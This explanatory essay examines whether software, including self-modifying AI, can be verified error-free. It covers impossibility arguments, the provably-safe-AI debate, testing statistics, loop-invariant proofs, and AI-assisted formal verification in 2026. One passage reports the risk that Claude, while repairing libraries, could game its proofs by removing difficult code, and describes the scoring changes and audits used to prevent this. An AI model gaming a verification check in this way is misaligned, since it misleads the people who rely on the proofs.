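# The limits of verifying software, including software that modifies itself

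## What "error-free" means and what the impossibility arguments claim

Software verification means checking whether a program does what its makers want. Engineers mainly do this by running the program on sample inputs or by proving mathematically what it will do. An old line of argument holds that any complex program contains errors and that no method can rule them all out. Since about 2010, people have also used this argument to dispute a newer hope that someone could know in advance that an advanced AI system is safe, even one that rewrites its own code.

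### One small program

In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram looks at many programs whose only task is to add one to a whole number. The programs are Turing machines. A Turing machine is a computer reduced to a tape, a head that moves along it one cell at a time, and a short table of rules for what the head writes and where it goes next. Wolfram puts a number on the tape in binary and reads off the result. One of his machines turns 4 into 5, 5 into 6 and 6 into 7, but it turns 7 into 9. It fails on every number whose binary form ends in 111, such as 7, 15 and 23, because the head makes a few extra moves on its way back and writes wrong digits.

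A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, or must never do, such as "for every whole number n, return n + 1". The philosophers Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, define an error as a failure to satisfy the specification, so a program can be called "error-free" only relative to a specification. If a program is given 7 and returns 9, that is an error under "return n + 1" but not under "return a number larger than n". As Wolfram points out, if the specification is simply the program's own text, the program cannot have a bug, because it always does what its text says.

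A program can also meet its specification without doing what its users need. Suppose a bakery numbers its queue tickets with a correct add-one program, but the display on the wall has only three digits. After ticket 999, the program returns 1000 and the display shows 000. The program has no error, but whoever wrote the specification forgot the display. Symons and Horner make the same point by noting that a saw and a stick of dynamite both satisfy the requirement to cut a piece of wood.

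The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, recounts a real case from cryptography in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe to be very hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's formal requirement had not covered that trick.

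### Testing, proof and checkers

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A tester who tried Wolfram's faulty machine on the numbers from 0 to 6 would see seven right answers and might well stop there.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. The add-one program has infinitely many inputs, but a finite proof can cover them all. Wolfram gives such a proof for a smaller machine that does work. Every binary number ends in a run of zero or more 1s, preceded by a 0 (a leading 0 if necessary). Adding one turns that 0 into a 1 and the 1s into 0s, so 1011 becomes 1100. The proof only needs to show, from the machine's rules, that the machine does this for a run of length zero, and that if it does this for a run of length m, it also does it for a run of length m + 1. Together these cover every run, and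 therefore every number.

A checker is any procedure that approves or rejects programs. It is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets it. Testing only the inputs from 0 to 6 is unsound, since it approves the faulty machine. A checker that approves only machines on a short list of those proved correct is sound but far from complete. Wolfram counts 8,934 correct add-one machines of the same size as the faulty one, and this checker would reject most of them. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a checker that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

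### The argument at full strength

The case against error-free software has four supports, and it is strongest when they stand together.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Mathematicians can translate statements about what programs do into statements of arithmetic, so no such set of axioms can settle every question about programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a related result, that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In physics, Werner Heisenberg discovered that the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less precise its momentum becomes. Computers consist of such particles, so nobody can know a computer's exact state, and a proof about code does not cover the behavior of the computer's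 electrons.

The third support is computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for when nobody can find a process's outcome faster than by running it. He thinks such processes are everywhere, even among tiny programs. He also argues that a program worth running must do some things nobody can foresee, since otherwise there would be no need to run it, and that this unforeseen behavior can include errors. The last support is experience. Programs that passed their tests still fail in use, and Wolfram's company has dealt with more than half a million bugs in four decades. A system that rewrites itself would face all four difficulties again with every new version.

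Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* groups the results of Heisenberg, Gödel and Turing as "ironclad limits on what we can know". Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, also groups quantum measurement and Gödel's theorem with irreducibility, though he suspects that the quantum limit is not real and comes from an incomplete analysis. Symons and Horner apply Turing's and Gödel's results directly to software, along with the huge number of paths through a program, and conclude that philosophers should drop the ideal of error-free software from their thinking about knowledge and ethics.

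### The quarrel over provably safe AI

In 2010 the argument was applied to a specific proposal, "Friendly AI". A Friendly AI would have goals that are good for people and would keep them while it improved itself. The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, wanted researchers to work out how to build one before anyone built a machine of human-level intelligence or above. Ben Goertzel, who had been the Institute's director of research while developing his own AI system, OpenCog, responded in an October 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

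Goertzel asked what "provably" could mean, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions. He argued that mathematical computers do not exist, and that physical computers follow laws that physicists keep revising, so the next revision might invalidate the proof. He said nobody knew how to define "safe" as a precise goal. He also strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable.

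Others doubted the proofs themselves. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the chance of a very bad outcome above 90 percent if the Singularity Institute switched on the AI it hoped to build (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*). He shared a worry raised by Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, that someone would show a design to be safe and the proof, or the formal notion of safety inside it, would then turn out to be wrong. The essayist Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, likewise calls proofs "empirically unreliable".

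The version that concerns software most directly came in January 2013. Fox and Sotala (2013) argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that even if researchers proved a design friendly, the people building it would have to cut corners and would make mistakes, so the proof would not carry over to the running program. A proof about a design does not cover the code that programmers then write. One commenter on the post worried that a single flipped bit in memory could set an AI that had been proved friendly to making paperclips. Another, who worked in cryptography, remembered a theorem in a major journal that failed when a student tried to implement it.

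The Institute's people did not claim that proofs could provide certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading theorist, said critics were attacking straw men and that he wanted to stop small chances of failure from adding up over a billion self-modifications. A colleague wrote in the same thread that "100% proofs of Friendliness aren't possible". That October, MIRI explained that nobody can be sure that a formal specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof contains no mistake. It still wanted proofs because it considered them more precise than any other method and a useful complement to testing. Both camps had given up absolute certainty and disagreed about how useful a proof is without it. Much the same dispute returned in 2024, when *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that forecasts about real-world systems are always estimates rather than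 guarantees.

### Five claims under one slogan

These critics made several different claims. The slogan that software can never be error-free can mean at least five things. In the list below, "correct" means that a program meets its specification, and a "theory" is a set of axioms and rules of proof.

- (a) No algorithm verifies every program.
- (b) In any given theory, some correct programs have no proof of correctness.
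- (c) No non-trivial program can be proved correct.
- (d) No non-trivial program is correct.
- (e) No physical run of a program is certain to follow the program.

The supports bear on different items. Turing's theorem bears on (a) and Gödel's on (b). Wolfram's dilemma and Goertzel's unpredictability concern something like (c). The worry about the flipped bit bears on (e), the only item Heisenberg's principle could bear on. Experience is the only one of the four that bears directly on (d), and people interpret it differently. The essay *Why software has bugs* argues from the same record that bug-free code is expensive, and that for most applications it isn't worth the extra time and money.

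Much of the slogan's force comes from moving from (a) and (b), which are backed by theorems, to (c) and (d), which would be far more alarming but do not follow from them. Claim (a) is about a single method that has to work for every program, so it leaves open whether any particular program can be verified. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge drew this distinction in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), replying to a paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues had argued from a result of type (a) that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI. The Centre answered that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones.

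Claim (b) is about only some programs, so it does not establish (c), which is about all programs. It is also an odd premise for (d), because it implies that correct programs exist, even if they lack proofs.

Similarly, though less obviously, (a) conflicts with (d). If every non-trivial program had an error, as (d) claims, a checker could answer "incorrect" for all of them and always be right. So anyone who thinks that no algorithm can sort the correct non-trivial programs from the incorrect ones has to reject (d).

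Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who favors building AI systems on formal proofs, uses Gödel to argue the opposite, that any safety property a system has can be formally proved. He relies on a different theorem, the completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. Claim (b) rests on statements that are true of the ordinary numbers but false in some other structure satisfying the same axioms, so the two theorems do not conflict.

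Even (c) would not imply (d), because a program that nobody can prove correct may still be correct. And (e) does not affect whether a program is correct. If a stray particle flips a bit while a correct add-one program is running, the answer may be wrong, but the fault is in the machine.

### Which programs are "non-trivial"?

Claims (c) and (d) exempt trivial programs, and a great deal depends on which those are.

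The word might mean "long". Symons and Horner say the difficulty starts at about ten yes-or-no branches, since ten branches already allow 1,024 paths. They suggest that the software in a home thermostat has fewer branches than that, but that almost no commercial software does.

It might mean useful, as in doing work that people need, such as arithmetic. Symons and Horner argue that no software required to implement arithmetic can be completely verified. Yet Wolfram has a proof for the add-one program, which does a kind of arithmetic. Symons and Horner reach a different conclusion because they require a separate check for every mathematical structure in which the axioms of arithmetic hold. There are infinitely many of these structures and each check takes time, so the checking never ends. Wolfram's proof only has to cover the ordinary whole numbers.

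Another candidate is "Turing-complete", which describes a programming language that can express any computation a Turing machine can carry out. Nearly all general-purpose languages are Turing-complete, but a program written in one can still be predictable. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. It is much harder to predict the behavior of a program that runs any other program a user gives it, and Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent AI would be a program of this kind.

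"Non-trivial" might also mean unpredictable, roughly as Wolfram and Goertzel use it. Wolfram describes a simple rule for a row of colored cells that produces a tangled, random-looking pattern, but he shows that the row always ends up with exactly twice as many colored cells as it began with. The property that matters is certain even though the details are hard to foresee. If "unpredictable" instead means that nobody can establish anything about a program except by running it, then (c) is true by definition, but it remains open which real programs, if any, fit that description.

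## What testing can show

In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) object to testing mainly because nobody has time to try every path through a program. They put the practical limit of complete testing at about 300 lines of code, and estimate that completely testing a 1,000-line program would take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Counting the paths

A path is one route through a program from start to finish. At a two-way branch, the program does one of two things depending on a condition, so each extra branch can double the number of paths. Symons and Horner estimate that real software averages one such branch every ten lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line program has 100 branches and 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If a tester could design, run and check one test per second, testing every path would take about 3 × 10^12 times the age of the universe, which is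 about 13.8 billion years, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds. (Symons and Horner give 10^13 because they take the age as ten billion years and round that down to 10^17 seconds.) They say that almost all modern scientific software is longer than 50,000 lines.

Faster testing doesn't help much. In a later paper, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, Symons and Horner imagine a tester who runs each test in the time light takes to travel one meter. The job would still take about ten thousand lifetimes of the universe.

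Nearly any real program has too many paths to test them all, but it may still be possible to know what the program does on every path. For example, a program might track the number of loaves in a bakery, x, which starts at 500. The program handles 100 orders in turn. If an order is no larger than x, the program subtracts it from x. Otherwise it refuses the order and leaves x unchanged. This makes 100 branches and 2^100 paths. The specification is that x must never fall below zero.

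If x is zero or more just before a branch, it is still zero or more afterward. When the order is no larger than x, subtracting it leaves zero or more, and when the order is larger, x does not change. A hundred checks like this cover all 2^100 paths, because every path consists of these same steps. Computer scientists call a statement like "x is at least zero" an invariant, because it is true at the start and after every step.

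The number of paths limits exhaustive testing but not reasoning about the program, which is easier or harder depending on how the program is built. If branch 90 relies on a value set in branch 3, checking branch 90 requires knowing a fact from much earlier in the program, and checking a tangled program may require a great many such facts. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, calls checking every path "an impossible feat, but unnecessary in well architected software". He cites a study of one large, long-lived system in which faults that crossed component boundaries took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults inside one component and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release.

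Symons and Horner discuss methods that reason about programs, but object that showing that a program matches a well-understood model generally takes about as long as testing all its paths. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, add that static analyzers, which examine code without running it, cannot take account of values that appear only when the program runs. These objections may hold for some programs, but not for all. Symons and Horner themselves report that model checkers, tools that search every state of a finite model, have verified circuits with at least 10^50 states. Imbert and Ardourel (2022), in *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, report that Airbus used a static analyzer called Astrée to prove that the A340's main flight-control program, which has 132,000 lines,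 has no runtime errors, such as dividing by zero. If that program branched once every ten lines, the number of paths through it would have almost 4,000 digits.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

Testers cannot try everything, but they can take a sample. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws test inputs at random from the same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By the usual convention, luck with less than a 5 percent chance is too much to believe in, so the largest believable p is the one that solves

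(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails at most about once in 1,000 uses.

Testing can provide useful evidence about most software, but far too little for the most critical software. A common requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. If each hour counts as one test, showing that a program meets the requirement takes about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or more than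 340,000 years.

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing cannot feasibly show that software is extremely reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by considering an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After watching it run for some number of hours without failing, the observer should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion.

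Fixing faults as they turn up does not get around this, because the faults that cause failures most often are fixed first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Hardly any tester would find a fault like that, and a single user could safely ignore it, but with a million copies in use it would cause about 200 errors a year.

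Testing is more practical for programs that receive inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could meet the same standard in 1.3 years if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. By the time Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), cheap computers had made much longer test runs feasible. The doubt then shifted to the test equipment, because even a billion passes are weak evidence if the program that checks the answers might be wrong.

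The bound also applies only to the version tested. A repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterward. If a program rewrites itself every week and testers run each version in real time, they can collect at most 168 failure-free hours per version. That is only enough to show that the version fails no more than about once in 56 hours.

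### Do software errors follow statistics at all?

Symons and Horner doubt that testers are entitled to make these calculations. Statistical inference requires a random variable, a quantity whose possible values have definite probabilities. In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, they argue that nobody can be sure the errors in a large program have such probabilities. Someone could extend a well-behaved program with code whose errors have no definite probabilities, and a sample might miss that code. In *Software Intensive Science*, they add that the necessary sample grows exponentially with the number of paths, from 100 tests for one path to 10,000 for two.

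Butler and Finelli had already given what looks like the right reply. They agree that a program is not itself random, since it is either right or wrong on each input. The randomness comes from the sequence of inputs it receives. The 3/n bound requires only that each randomly drawn input either belongs to the set on which the program fails or does not, however irregular that set is. The number of paths does not appear in the derivation, much as an opinion poll doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. A sample can miss a bad piece of code, but if the tests resemble real use, users will seldom reach that code either.

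That "if" is where I think the real difficulty lies, so it deserves more weight than the worry about random variables.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Attackers are the extreme case because they look for the one input in a trillion that fails and send it on purpose, so a tiny probability of failure gives no protection against them.

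A bound on how often a program fails also does not show where its errors are. Horner and Symons define "characterizing" a program's errors as stating all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe how the errors are distributed. Sampling cannot do that, but users often need to know something far less demanding, such as that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* (2014), a reply to the 2014 paper, Angius accepts that paper's main argument but denies that untestable paths set software apart. Physicists also infer general laws from a limited number of cases, without observing every falling body. In *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing*, Angius treats requirements as hypotheses about a program and tests as attempts to refute them.

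The comparison with physics is fair, but it leaves out two differences. First, a bridge that holds ten tons will almost certainly hold nine, but software that works on one input may fail on a nearby one, as Littlewood and Strigini emphasize. Wolfram's faulty machine, for example, gets 6 right and 7 wrong. Second, programmers can read the program's text and reason from it, while physicists have to guess at nature's laws.

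Primiero (2014), in *On the ontology of the computing process*, is more sympathetic to Symons and Horner and treats the number of paths as a measure of how uncertain a program's outcome is. But Primiero argues that greater complexity makes it more important to establish correctness, for example by certification, which shows in advance that every future run will be correct. Horner and Symons reply that the number of paths is definite and that the uncertainty is about the errors. They also agree with Angius that programmers use static analyzers too little.

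### Every large program so far has had bugs

The argument from experience relies on the long record of errors in finished programs rather than on this theory. Error rates are often expressed as defects per 1,000 lines of code, and the figures depend heavily on who counts and how. In 2013 the company Coverity ran its static analyzer over a large body of C and C++ code and reported 0.59 defects per 1,000 lines in open-source projects and 0.72 in commercial ones. Such a tool detects only certain kinds of mistake, so the true rates may well be higher. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study in which Les Hatton examined the output of about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, and found it accurate to at most one significant digit.

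The journalist Charles Fishman reported in 1996 that the three most recent versions of NASA's space shuttle software, of 420,000 lines each, had one error apiece. That is about 0.002 errors per 1,000 lines, hundreds of times lower than Coverity's figures, although the shuttle team counted errors that people had found and Coverity counted warnings from a tool.

In 2026 AI models found flaws that years of testing had missed. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Tests can run a line that often and still miss a failure that occurs only with a combination of values they never tried. In October The Next Web reported, in *PHP rushes out emergency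 patches*, that the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, had issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula to judge a method by its record. If the method has had the same result in all of n independent trials, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance of that result next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They apply the formula to successes, but it works equally well for failures. If 1,000 large programs have all had bugs, the chance that the next one has a bug is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 percent. A large program that people write, test and ship in the usual way almost certainly has bugs.

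But the formula assumes that the next program resembles the earlier ones. The shuttle's record suggests that the way people build software can change its error rate enormously, and a program with a machine-checked proof is built differently from most earlier programs. Such programs are also scarce in the historical record, so it provides little evidence about them. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they said that proofs did not yet do so for any problem.

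Proof also provides a kind of evidence that testing cannot. However many tests a program passes, 3/n never reaches zero, so testing alone can never show that the program has no errors. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe efforts to prove the absence of bugs as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults. Judging how strong that evidence is requires knowing how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and they complained that nobody was collecting those figures.

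## How a program is proved correct, and how much software has been

The bakery program handles exactly 100 orders, so 100 checks are enough to prove it correct. Most programs contain loops that repeat as often as the input requires, so nobody can list all the checks in advance. A proof about such a loop needs one argument that covers every repetition.

### One loop, proved in full

This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

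```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
return s
```

When n is 4, s takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10.

The specification has two parts. The precondition must be true before the program starts, and here it requires n to be a whole number that is not negative. The postcondition must be true when the program finishes, and here it requires s to equal n(n + 1)/2, the usual formula for this sum. The proof covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition. Given −3, for example, the program returns 0, although the formula gives 3.

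The proof also needs an invariant. A suitable one is "s = i(i + 1)/2, and i is at most n". The argument then has three steps:

- **Start.** Both s and i are 0, and 0 × 1/2 is 0. The precondition guarantees that 0 is at most n.
- **Each pass.** Suppose the invariant is true and the loop is about to run again, which means that i is less than n. The pass adds 1 to i and then adds the new i to s. So s becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. That is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. And since i was a whole number below n, i + 1 is at most n.
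- **End.** The loop stops only when i is no longer less than n. By the invariant, i is at most n, so i equals n. Putting n in place of i in the formula gives the postcondition.

These steps show that the answer is right if the loop stops, but not that it stops. Suppose the programmer forgot the line that adds 1 to i. Then i and s would both stay at 0 and the invariant would remain true, but for any n above 0 the program would run forever. To rule this out, the proof needs a termination measure, a whole number that falls on every pass and never goes below zero. Here n − i works. It starts at n and falls by 1 on each pass, so the loop stops after n passes.

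This proof, like the one for the add-one program, covers infinitely many inputs. It doesn't depend on a particular value of n, so the algebra in the second step applies to every pass of every run.

Most of the skill is in choosing an invariant that is true from the beginning and still strong enough at the end to imply the postcondition. "s is at least zero" is also true throughout, but it is too weak to show what s equals at the end. "s = n(n + 1)/2" would be strong enough, but it is usually false at the start.

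The proof also assumes that s can grow without limit, but many programs store numbers in 32 bits. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it gives 0. With 32-bit numbers, the program first gives a wrong answer at n = 92,682, so the proof needs a stricter precondition, that n is at most 92,681. Anyone who tries to write the proof with 32-bit numbers will discover this, because the algebra in the second step fails without that precondition.

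### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

People make mistakes in arguments like this, especially when the program has thousands of lines. A proof assistant is software that checks such arguments. The user writes the program, the specification and the proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant's kernel checks every step of the proof against a fixed list of rules. If one step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof. Two widely used proof assistants are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

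Besides the kernel, which checks proofs, a proof assistant contains other software, such as editors and tools that search for proofs, but mistakes there cannot make a false theorem pass. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says that users need to trust only the kernel. They can also export a proof and run it through checkers written by other people. At a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers listed several independent kernels and pointed out that a disagreement between two of them would expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

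Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose that ten different moves are possible at each step and that the shortest proof takes 50 steps. Someone searching blindly has 10^50 sequences to consider, but a checker only has to look at the 50 steps of the proof. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for large language models, since the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

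Some tools do part of the proof search themselves. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions, invariants and termination measures, and an automatic solver tries to find the rest of the proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that most software developers have never learned to write these annotations. Dafny's users also have to trust much more software than a small kernel.

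### The first large proofs

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof of seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It shares out memory and processor time among other programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. The team proved that a much shorter, abstract description of seL4 allows everything the C code can do, so no request from a program can make seL4 crash, loop forever or write outside its own memory. The proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code, the startup code and the hardware were all correct. Researchers later extended it to the compiled machine code, so on some processors the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

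seL4 had 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, so each person verified roughly two lines per working day. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel's about 40 million lines would take some 90,000 person-years.

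CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, so a proof about source code is worth less without a reliable compiler. Xavier Leroy's group in France proved that if a C program has a well-defined meaning, the assembly code CompCert produces for it behaves only in ways the C program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification because it is a realistic compiler that also makes programs faster. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The Dafny paper reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

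CompCert has also been part of an unusually direct test of whether proof makes a difference. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah published a study that tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, or with different settings of the same one, and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

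CompCert's wrong-code errors came from its front end, which reads the C text and had no proof at that time. The team also found a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted that one kind of instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, so CompCert could generate an instruction that did not exist, which the next tool in the chain rejected. But in the parts that Leroy's group had proved, Csmith found none of the errors it found in the corresponding parts of other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors.

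This is good evidence that the proof worked, since the same people used the same tool on compilers with and without proofs. It also provides a little of the data Littlewood and Strigini wanted on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. But it's only one compiler, and experts spent years on it.

CompCert's users still had to trust the compiler for another language, OCaml, because CompCert is written in Coq and then translated into OCaml. CakeML, a project that Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2014, removed this kind of dependence for a large part of the programming language Standard ML. They proved their compiler correct and then ran it on its own source code inside the proof assistant. This produced machine code for the compiler and a proof about that machine code. Their theorem covered a complete interactive system, which reads a program, compiles it, runs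 it and prints only results that the language's definition allows.

### 123 libraries

For years these systems were exceptions, because few organizations could afford experts who wrote two verified lines a day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for common tasks such as reading a file format. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification.

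Writing specifications for 123 libraries by hand would have been slow, so the team took them from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds random data to more than a thousand open-source projects to see whether they crash. For each entry point that it tests, there is a short program called a fuzz harness, which takes some bytes and passes them to the library. Lim and colleagues explain how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems:

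1. They compiled the harness and the library together into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple, openly published instruction set. The compiler added checks that crash the program if it uses memory improperly or does something that the C language leaves undefined.
2. Software combined this program with a mathematical description of RISC-V and Linux to produce the statement to prove. Nobody wrote any part of the statement by hand.
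3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library, and the software generated a new statement for Claude to prove.

The statement is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without misusing memory or failing its own internal checks. This must be true for every arrangement of the program's memory and every response from Linux that the description allows. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Some harnesses also check a stronger property, for example that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, and the proof then establishes that property too.

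OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a typical proof, for a program of 18,000 instructions, is about 600,000 lines long, and puts the total at about 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read those lines, but people do need to examine the harness and the statement being proved, and to trust the description of RISC-V and Linux, the proof assistant Rocq, and the computer it ran on.

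Trying to write the proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a reserved block of memory) in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. Many of the original libraries did not meet the specification, so the theorems are often about repaired versions.

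Letting Claude make repairs created a risk that it would make a theorem easy to prove by removing the difficult code, since a program that does nothing never crashes. To discourage this, the team lowered Claude's score for changing a library and raised it for proving which inputs a change affected. They also logged and audited every change.

### What the 123 proofs leave out

The description of the machine covers only a program that runs on its own in a single thread, doing one thing at a time. It doesn't cover programs that load parts of their code while running, and it assumes that the hardware behaves normally. Most computers also have x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V ones. The x86 instruction set is considerably harder to describe, but eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof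 that covers a complete Linux program on x86 from beginning to end. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof with AI models and expert guidance, and believe it is the first of its kind.

Lim and colleagues raise a more serious objection. A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so a proof about the harness covers only that way of using the library. They illustrate this with a small library of their own that reads data in pieces. Suppose there are 64 bytes of data, and a program reads 40 and then tries to read another 40. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the second request with the full 64, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes beyond the end. The harness reads only once, and on a first read the comparison is correct. A proof that the harness never crashes would therefore be valid even though the library has a dangerous bug.

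Their solution is a harness that uses its input to choose which functions to call and in what order, while ruling out orders that the library's rules forbid. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have written such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges. The proofs will be harder because they need an invariant about the library's stored data that stays true after any sequence of calls. For the small library, that invariant would have to include that the current position never goes past the end of the data.

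### How AI has changed the cost

The 123 libraries are the largest example, but AI tools had been taking over parts of the work throughout 2026. In February a prover called Aleph proved two theorems about Plonky3, Rust code that produces cryptographic proofs for production systems. The theorems state that the value a function returns never exceeds either of two limits. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports that AI handled routine steps like these well, but that people still had to find the loop invariants. The sample was small, and the limitation didn't last long. A library that reads files is full of loops, so by October Claude must have been finding many invariants.

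AI agents have also verified an operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small teaching system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the proof deals with the individual bytes of the compiled program and allows several processors to share memory. Length also matters less when no person has to write or read the proof.

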